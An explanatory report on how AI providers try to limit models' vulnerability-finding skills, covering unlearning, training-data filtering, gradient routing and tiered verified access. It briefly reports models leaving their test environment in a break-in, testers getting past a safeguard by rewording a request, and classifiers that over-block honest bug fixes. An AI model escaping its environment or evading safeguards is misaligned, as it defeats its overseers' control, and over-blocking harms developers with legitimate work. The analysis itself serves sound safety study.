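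A routing company, which passes customers' requests to different models, could produce better evidence. It could use its logs to measure how often a customer sends the same request to another model within minutes of a block, and how often the same customer does so when nothing was blocked. The difference would be an estimate of how many people change models because of the safeguards, at least for that task. Anthropic can tell that a blocked user has stopped asking, but not whether she fixed the bug by hand, gave up or took it to another model.

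## Removing the capability from the model

A classifier is meant to catch requests that use a model's ability to find vulnerabilities, but it leaves that ability in place. A provider could instead try to remove the ability. If that worked, the provider wouldn't need to block suspicious requests, and a jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker find vulnerabilities. Removal is especially attractive for open-weight models, because a developer can't make the people who download a model run a classifier with it.

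Developers have two main ways to remove a capability from a model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The best published results for both concern facts about dangerous biology rather than a skill like reading code.

### RMU, an unlearning method from 2024

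*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from a model. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25 percent. The questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge that the researchers did not want to publish. The revised version has 1,987 cybersecurity questions, more than 60 percent of which concern finding vulnerabilities and preparing attacks.

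The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), needs two collections of text. The forget set resembles what the model should lose. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages about attack techniques. Another model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 9. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, which represents what the model should keep.

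When a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. RMU retrains the model so that its activations become useless on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set. It does this with a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. One part of it is the forget loss:

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖*M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖² over the forget set

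Here *t* is a token, and *M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) is the list of activations that the model in training produces for it at one chosen layer. The list **u** has the same number of entries and sets a random direction, which the researchers draw once, scale to length 1 and keep fixed. The number *c* sets how large the activations should become, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. A small forget loss means every token in the forget set produces nearly the same large, meaningless activations. Li and colleagues found that later layers then had trouble processing the text.

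The other part is the retain loss:

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖*M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) − *M*<sub>frozen</sub>(*t*)‖² over the retain set

*M*<sub>frozen</sub>(*t*) is what the original model produces for the same token, so this loss grows whenever retraining changes how the model reads ordinary text. The full loss adds the two:

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

A larger *α* puts more weight on preserving the model and less on forgetting. Training adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it.

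### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU is a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, and the last two columns give the scores for two of them.

| Model | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college computer science | MMLU, computer security |
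|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

On the WMDP questions, all three models fell close to chance, while their overall MMLU scores dropped by only one or two points. Three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr removed less cybersecurity knowledge and did more damage elsewhere. The knowledge also seemed to be missing from the activations, since a simple classifier could predict the correct answers from them only slightly better than chance.

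The computer security scores fell much further, by 20 to 38 points, although Li and colleagues had wanted to keep basic security knowledge, such as what ransomware is. They concluded that the method "unlearns too much". The overall MMLU score barely reflects this loss because computer security is one of 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Yi's 38-point drop would lower its average by only two-thirds of a point.

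A retain set closer to the restricted subject might have protected more. Li and colleagues collected one for cybersecurity, with texts on databases, web development and other general programming topics. But RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because training on similar material could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. This is a serious problem for bug-fixing, since the texts that would best protect a model's skill at repair are also most like the forget set.

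None of these tests measured how well the models repaired programs. But Li and colleagues warned that much knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is dual-use, and that unlearning it may harm defenders as much as attackers.

### The invoice function in both sets

Some WMDP questions test factual knowledge, such as what a well-known hacking tool does. Such facts appear in relatively few documents, and a programmer seldom needs them to repair an invoice page. A model can learn to notice a missing check from many more sources, including security reports, code reviews, textbooks, tests and ordinary programs that perform the check correctly.

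Suppose a provider tries to remove the skill with RMU anyway. It puts a security report in the forget set. The report begins with the shop's invoice function and then explains that any customer can fetch any invoice. To keep the model's ability to repair code, the provider puts a record of an ordinary bug fix in the retain set. The record begins with the same function and then shows the corrected version.

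In models of this kind, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the text before it. The model therefore produces identical activations for the function in both documents, and the two parts of the loss pull them in different directions. Call the original activations for one token **a** and the new ones **m**. If the two documents count equally, that token contributes

‖**m** − *c* · **u**‖² + *α*‖**m** − **a**‖²

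to the loss, which is smallest when

**m** = (*c* · **u** + *α***a**) / (1 + *α*)

With *α* at 1, the activations end up halfway between their original values and the meaningless ones, and the model reads the function badly whether it is writing a report or a patch. With *α* at 9, they are nine-tenths of the way from the meaningless values to the original ones, so the model mostly keeps its ability to repair code and to find flaws. No value of *α* removes one ability and keeps the other, at least while the model is reading the function.

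The documents do differ after that point, and RMU could train the model so that its activations are disrupted only where the report begins. The model might then be unable to write the report but still write the patch, from which a reader can infer the flaw. This would remove one way the model can describe vulnerabilities, and the developer would no longer get an explanation of her bug.

Disruption is also a bad way for a coding agent to fail. When Li and colleagues tried to force an unlearned model to answer questions about restricted subjects, it produced gibberish. Gibberish is harmless as a reply to a question about making influenza more dangerous, but an agent that started producing it halfway through a repair, because its notes had begun to resemble a security report, could leave the shop with a broken invoice page.

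A provider could reduce the conflict by putting only attack code in the forget set, because an exploit has less in common with an ordinary bug fix than a vulnerability report does. The provider would then give up on withholding flaw-finding and try to withhold only exploit writing.

### Methods that replaced RMU

Researchers have since developed stronger unlearning methods. Circuit breaking also uses a forget set and a retain set, but it turns each harmful activation at right angles to the one the original model produced, rather than driving them all toward one random direction. This is meant to erase the information that lay along the original direction. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations to try to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

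These methods still require someone to decide which examples the model should lose and which it should keep. If the invoice function were in both sets, circuit breaking would have much the same conflict as RMU.

The tests have changed less than the methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, still uses WMDP on Zephyr-7B, and MMLU to test what remains. Reusing this setup makes new methods easy to compare with older ones, but Zephyr is far smaller than current models, and a model can answer questions about security without being able to search a program for flaws.

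Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so a model might score well above chance without the relevant knowledge.

Another weakness of unlearning is that later training has restored abilities that RMU and other methods had suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that methods applied after training struggle to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough, so they tried instead to prevent the model from acquiring the unwanted knowledge.

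### Filtering out the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used unfiltered data for one and removed most documents related to biological weapons from the data for the others. Each training run used 550 billion tokens, so differences between the models should come mainly from the filtering.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In an optional second stage, a small classifier read the rest and decided which were actually about the restricted subject. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

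O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict filter, which removed every document the term search flagged, with a weaker one, which used the classifier in the last phase of training to decide which flagged documents to keep. In that phase, the search flagged 9.4 percent of documents, and the classifier kept nearly half of them. Like Anthropic's safety margin, both filters deliberately excluded more than necessary.

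The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that made them judge each answer separately. On other subjects, they performed as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

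O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount in absolute terms, because someone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would probably be smaller for software, because code is much easier to find than expert writing about pathogens.

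Filtering stopped working when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the summary along with the question, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned. Models protected by circuit breaking, however, resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods, though no combination they tested resisted every attack.

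### From biology to code

In biology, supplying the information in the prompt is a special case, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the right paper may not need the model to read it. Requests to fix code, however, normally include the code, and the invoice function contains nearly everything a model needs to know about the flaw. Filtering would therefore have to remove the model's ability to reason about code in the prompt.

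O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data, whereas general tendencies, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests, don't depend on such knowledge. Filtering has been much less successful against those tendencies. Finding flaws in code doesn't belong clearly to either group. Some of it requires specialised knowledge, for example of how a particular processor handles memory, and a filter might remove that. But noticing that a function doesn't check who called it is closer to general reasoning, and a model can learn to do it from almost any well-written program.

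A filter would also have trouble recognising the relevant documents. The record of the shop's repair might mention invoices, customers and owners but no security terms, so a word list would let it through. A stricter filter could remove all bug fixes, since each one pairs faulty code with a correction or an explanation of the fault. That would also remove the records from which a model learns to fix bugs.

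O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the restricted questions. Doing the same with code would be riskier for ordinary users. A model trained to treat ownership checks as unnecessary might miss the flaw in the invoice function, but it would also write new functions with the same flaw.

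The experiments leave the question open, because the models were small and had no training in following instructions, and the researchers filtered out only biology data. Finding out how much of the capability a filter removes would require a capable coding model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The closest real test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

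Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security content in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks successfully. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

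Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained on all the data. For each task, the model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed vulnerability, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 percent.

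Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released version kept 47.7 of those points, about five-sixths. An attacker might narrow the difference further by making more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt were independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89 percent, nearly the unfiltered version's score after three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less.

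The result supports Katie Moussouris's argument that a model good at repairing code can't easily be made bad at attacking it. Most of the improvement over K3 remained even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the later training, so much of it probably came from general coding practice. Or the filter may have missed relevant data. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the removal didn't affect what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start, and a company that did the same with a large coding model might get a bigger reduction.

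The test measured only exploitation. Each task used a known flaw, and the hint gave the model further help, so the scores don't show how well either version could discover flaws. Discovery has more in common with ordinary debugging than exploit-writing does. Removing security material lowered the exploit-writing score by only 9.5 points, so it would probably have lowered a discovery score by less.

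The released model shows no obvious loss of coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2, compared with 55.95 for K3. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, which could have made up for a few points lost to the filtering. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro on coding would reveal any such loss, but Moonshot reported a comparison only for hacking.

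Moonshot wanted open models not to extend the limits of what AI can do in cybersecurity. It met this modest goal by its own standard, since it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The removal also lowered K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that solved 85.7 percent of the tasks.

Like Anthropic's July policy on "high-uplift" flaw-finding, this goal depends on what other models can do. But Anthropic can retrain a classifier when the public baseline changes, whereas Moonshot can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. Filtering out the skill entirely would have removed that benefit.

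### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic had tried to weaken a model's cybersecurity skills half a year earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to ITPro. This means it tried to lower the model's cybersecurity skills without affecting its other skills. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.7 also came with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests, so the company did not rely on the reduction alone.

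The published results are consistent with the effort having had some success. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Releases Opus 4.7, Not as ‘Broadly Capable’ as Mythos AI* reports improvements of more than 10 percent in agentic coding on Anthropic's benchmarks, but thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises the model card as showing cybersecurity abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, the previous version.

That pattern could have other causes. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 more on tasks that do little for its cybersecurity skills, and coding benchmarks don't all measure the reasoning needed to find flaws. Only a comparison like Moonshot's, with a version trained without the reduction, could distinguish these explanations.

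Opus 4.7 kept much of the capability despite whatever Anthropic removed, as it was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report on Fable. Holding a model at its predecessor's level is also a weaker goal than removing a capability, because the predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already helped Mozilla find security flaws in Firefox.

For Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic relied on classifiers and trained refusals. It had a practical reason not to remove the skill during training. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, whose users need that model to find flaws, and training a second large model without the skill would be very expensive.

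### Keeping a capability in a separate part

Gradient routing could in principle produce both versions from one training run. Normally, each training example can change parameters throughout the network. With gradient routing, developers mark the examples that teach a restricted subject and let them change only a reserved group of parameters. After training, developers can delete that group from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted partners.

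*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested the idea on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to the subject and directed what the model learned from them into a small part of its first eight layers. Deleting that part initially made the model much worse at predicting all kinds of text. After some retraining, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on text related to biological weapons, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text. The effect extended beyond the 20 tokens, which suggests that related knowledge had collected in the same place.

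*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) developed an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking, and examined what happens when some labels are wrong. With data filtering, the model learns from every restricted document that the filter misses. With routing, once marked examples had placed the restricted knowledge in the reserved parameters, unmarked documents on the same subject mostly changed those parameters too. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the method has mainly been tested at small scale.

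The same effect could be a drawback for code. It helps in biology because the unmarked documents most similar to the restricted ones are usually restricted documents that somebody failed to mark. In programming, many of them would be ordinary bug fixes. The reserved parameters might then absorb some of the skill needed to fix bugs, and the public version would lose it when those parameters were deleted. If the model instead learned debugging in the rest of its network, much of the reasoning needed to find the missing ownership check would also be there and would remain after the deletion.

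## Access for verified users

A provider that can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing them can still decide who gets to use that ability. Under tiered access, the public gets strict safeguards, and users who have verified their identity get looser ones. The provider then has information that isn't in the request, such as the user's name and employer, which distinguishes the shop's developer from a thief.

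OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity, and both expanded them several times during 2026.

### From application to withdrawal

A user applies from the account she intends to use and describes her security work. OpenAI reviews each request and warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The provider then checks the applicant's identity. According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

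Approval makes an account worth stealing, so the account needs protection too. An individual who applies to OpenAI must set up at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device that won't work on a fake login page. The user can then no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

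OpenAI's approved users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. After approving a user, the provider loosens the safeguards. It can switch off classifiers, offer a model trained to refuse less, or do both. Approval alone may change nothing, since in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, an approved user still has to turn on the reduced safeguards before making a request.

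Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), describes the arrangement as one in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

A provider has good reason to block less for verified users, because a classifier's blocks would fall more heavily on honest work in this group. If verification reduced the malicious share in the earlier example from one coding session in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the same classifier would block about 1,050 honest sessions for each malicious one it stopped, instead of about 105. The real ratio would probably be higher, since security teams routinely do the work that classifiers tend to flag. However, blocking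 less also means weaker defences against any attacker who gets into the verified group.

### Two requests at OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels in May 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model in limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels using two requests, one to produce a working demonstration of a published vulnerability and one to try it on a live system.

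| Level | Demonstrate a published flaw | Try it on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Blocked, or refused with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Completed | Declined, with an offer to help check the user's own systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Built the tool and ran it successfully against a local test service |

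Neither request requires the model to discover anything, because the flaw was already public. The middle level separates demonstrating a flaw from attacking a particular installation, and that line is easier to draw than one between finding a flaw and fixing it. It also gives a verified developer a test that proves her patch works, which is what a cautious classifier is most likely to withhold from her.

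The request to try the attack on a live system doesn't mention permission. GPT-5.5-Cyber evidently treated the user's approved status as enough, at least in this shortened example. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks stealing login details, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The top level of access therefore gave users more of an ability that the ordinary model already had.

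### Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers for verified users. Daybreak Blue reduces the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or getting around a login.

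| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI intends Blue for work such as reviewing code and checking patches, so the small difference on these requests doesn't mean Blue performs poorly. The announcement gives no completion rate for that more ordinary work, which would better measure what a typical defender gains.

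The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A maintainer who wants flaws found and explained may therefore lose little by having only Blue.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. It is a version of OpenAI's flagship, Astra, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained it to find exploitable vulnerabilities, confirm them and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. An organisation needs approval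 for Daybreak Red and then separate approval for this model, and programs can reach it only from internet addresses the organisation has registered.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. This put them at a greater disadvantage by late November, because OpenAI kept its standard safeguards on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users. A verified independent researcher could use either the strongest public model with the standard safeguards or an older model with fewer. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

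### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first offered the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing, which it launched on April 7, 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The programme began with about 50 participants. A June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

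Meanwhile, a separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level and, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, was free and open to professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards interrupted. In a September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic told one company that it would no longer block activities such as basic penetration testing (authorised test attacks) by default. The approval covered only one of the company's Anthropic accounts, and any other would need its own application.

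On October 6, Anthropic combined the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 as well as the latest Opus and Sonnet models. The main differences between them are these:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
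| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

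Security rules get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Organisations must also replace their API keys, the secrets that programs use to connect to the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the tier will also require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks and require devices that the organisation controls.

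Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. By default, approval covers only a user's own security work, including independent bug hunting, so a firm that serves clients needs further approval.

Some uses stay blocked in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

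Partners in the Glasswing programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have found with weaker models. Two days after the new tiers were introduced, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider effort to support defenders and conceded that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough.

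### What identity shows about a request

A verified identity is useful evidence of authority. A registered testing firm with certified staff, unlike an anonymous account, has a plausible reason to want an exploit. Verification also makes users accountable, because the provider can ban a person instead of an email address and the police know whom to look for.

Verification reveals much less about intent. Someone with a passport and a clean record may be planning a first crime, and an honest employee may later fall out with her employer. The rule against stated malicious intent will not catch people who keep their intent to themselves.

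An identity check also can't establish who is using the account two months later. Security keys and short-lived credentials make accounts harder to steal, but malware on a laptop can still send requests as the logged-in user. That is probably one reason Anthropic's higher tiers have rules about devices and outgoing network traffic.

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish who owns the code. The thief with a copy of the shop's invoice function could be a registered software developer who passes every check. The function contains nothing that identifies its owner. A rule that users may examine only their own code would stop much honest work, because anyone may read open-source software and companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This makes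 the organisation responsible, but Anthropic still has to trust its confirmation.

In its May announcement, OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check mainly helps establish who the user is.

The model itself can also exceed its user's authority. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the models that left their test environment were working for OpenAI, so verifying the user's identity would not have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from models that misbehave as well as from people who misuse them. Training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within scope addresses the risk from misbehaving models, which vetting users cannot address.

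### The developer who never applies

The shop's developer thinks she has a billing problem, so she has no reason to join a programme for security professionals. Both companies' rules suggest that she doesn't need to. OpenAI lists secure code review and patching among the uses of its ordinary models. Anthropic tells customers that everyday secure development doesn't require verification.

But the ordinary safeguards also make the most mistakes. Anthropic describes those on its public models as conservative and says that they "block most cyber work" while it continues to reduce false positives for secure coding. If a classifier stops the agent as the agent finds the missing ownership check, the developer learns only then that her bug counts as cybersecurity. She can apply for access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days, but customers can still read each other's invoices while she waits.

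Her employer could solve this. On Anthropic's Team plans, one approval covers every user in the organisation, so she could have Defense Access without knowing about it. Larger companies on Enterprise plans have to choose who gets it, and Anthropic recommends it only for the security team and developers whose work is related to security. A company that followed this advice might well leave out the person who maintains the invoice page.

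OpenAI's switch in Codex causes a similar problem. Even a verified developer would have to turn on the reduced safeguards before asking about wrong invoices, and she would have no reason to. Tiered access works best for people who know in advance that they are doing security work, but in ordinary debugging the agent often discovers that a bug is a security issue before the user does.

### Matching credentials to outputs

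*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes basing access on the content of each answer instead of giving users a general level of access. Classifiers would sort a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and a user would receive an answer only if her verified credentials, for example her institutional affiliation, met the requirements for its category. A virologist could get detailed answers about viruses without also getting help with exploits.

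Wybitul also suggests building the classifier from small modules inside the model, trained with gradient routing to detect when the model is producing restricted material. This is meant to avoid relying on an outside monitor less capable than the model it checks. The idea is theoretical, and it would have the same difficulty with code as other uses of gradient routing.

For the shop's developer, the proposal's one advantage over the existing programmes is that she wouldn't have to predict that she was doing security work, since the system would request a credential only when the output required one. The request would still interrupt her halfway through the repair, and it isn't clear what credential she could show. Virologists usually work for institutions that can vouch for them, whereas anyone can write software, and volunteers maintain much of it. The shop could confirm that it employs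 her, but the provider would still need to know that the shop owns the code.

Wybitul doesn't specify how to verify users or which categories to use. Somebody would have to decide which credentials to trust, how often to recheck them, and what proof to accept from people without an employer. The proposal offers a sensible structure for access rules, but "will solve" is too strong while these questions have no answers.

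### Delay, documents and privacy

The engineer behind ./techtipsy objected to the wait and the identity check, although Defense Access would probably have covered his blocked repair. Anthropic now aims to decide such applications in two days, and it gives applicants for higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Companies can also apply before they need access, which is reasonable for a professional incident response team but doesn't help someone who discovers the need during an emergency.

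Requiring identity documents adds a risk, because a stolen passport scan is harder to replace than a stolen password. When Anthropic introduced document checks for some flagged accounts in the summer, it used an outside company, Persona. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users had already criticised Persona's data retention policies and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. Anthropic replied that the checks would affect only a small subset of users and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts. That reply applies less well to the access programme, where every individual applicant must show a document.

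Data storage is a particular worry for defenders because their requests may contain unpublished flaws in their own products. Anyone who broke into the stored data would get a list of those flaws. The companies have a good reason to keep the data, because fewer classifiers apply to approved users and the companies have to rely more on monitoring. Customer-controlled storage, which Anthropic announced in September, would reduce the danger, but it isn't generally available yet.

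### The power to choose among defenders

Tiered access also gives AI companies influence over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and suggests that those with access could build products that others can't match. It also notes that restricting access lets the companies keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while selling them to approved customers.

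Published criteria are a partial answer. In June, firms had to persuade Anthropic to put them on a list, but since October they have been able to read what evidence each tier requires. The companies still decide who gets access. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves room for favouring large or well-known firms. An independent body could review refusals, but neither company's published rules provide for one.

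O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford compliance contracts and leaves out the independent maintainers whose software those companies use. The maintainers have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. O'Shei accepts that a head start for some defenders is welcome, but expects everyone to need protection once similar models become widely available.

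This criticism is stronger for some tiers than for others. Volunteers can't apply as individuals for GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Red Team Access, but they can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access if they have a paid plan. Katie Moussouris had predicted that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. The October rules make that less likely, since a single maintainer can now apply for a tier that includes it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many applicants it rejects, so it is hard to tell how open the programmes are in practice.

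Foreign users also have to worry about their nationality, because the June export controls showed that the US government could cut off access on that basis overnight. When the government first relented, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. Foreigners can evidently apply, since Glasswing has since had members abroad and Anthropic accepts national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue. But a European power company that wants Specialized Access has to satisfy a review in which a foreign government takes part.

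Both companies subsidise model use for defenders who might otherwise go without it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits pay for using a model, but they don't make anyone eligible for a higher tier or give volunteers time to apply. In October, Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers receive the findings and proposed patches without having to operate the models themselves.

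## Tools that return the fix but not the model

When Anthropic gives open-source maintainers free scans, it sets the task and runs the model, and the maintainers receive a report without sending the model any requests. A company can build a similar product in which the model searches for vulnerabilities in the background and the user receives only a defined result, such as a finding or a suggested patch.

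Anthropic explained its reasons in August 2026, when it extended Mythos 5 to customers outside Project Glasswing. It wrote that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harmful uses. It said the risk is much lower if users can receive only a patch or a security alert. The company gave no measurements, but the reasoning is plausible. Amazon's testers got a different answer from Fable by rewording their request, which users can't do with a product that accepts no requests.

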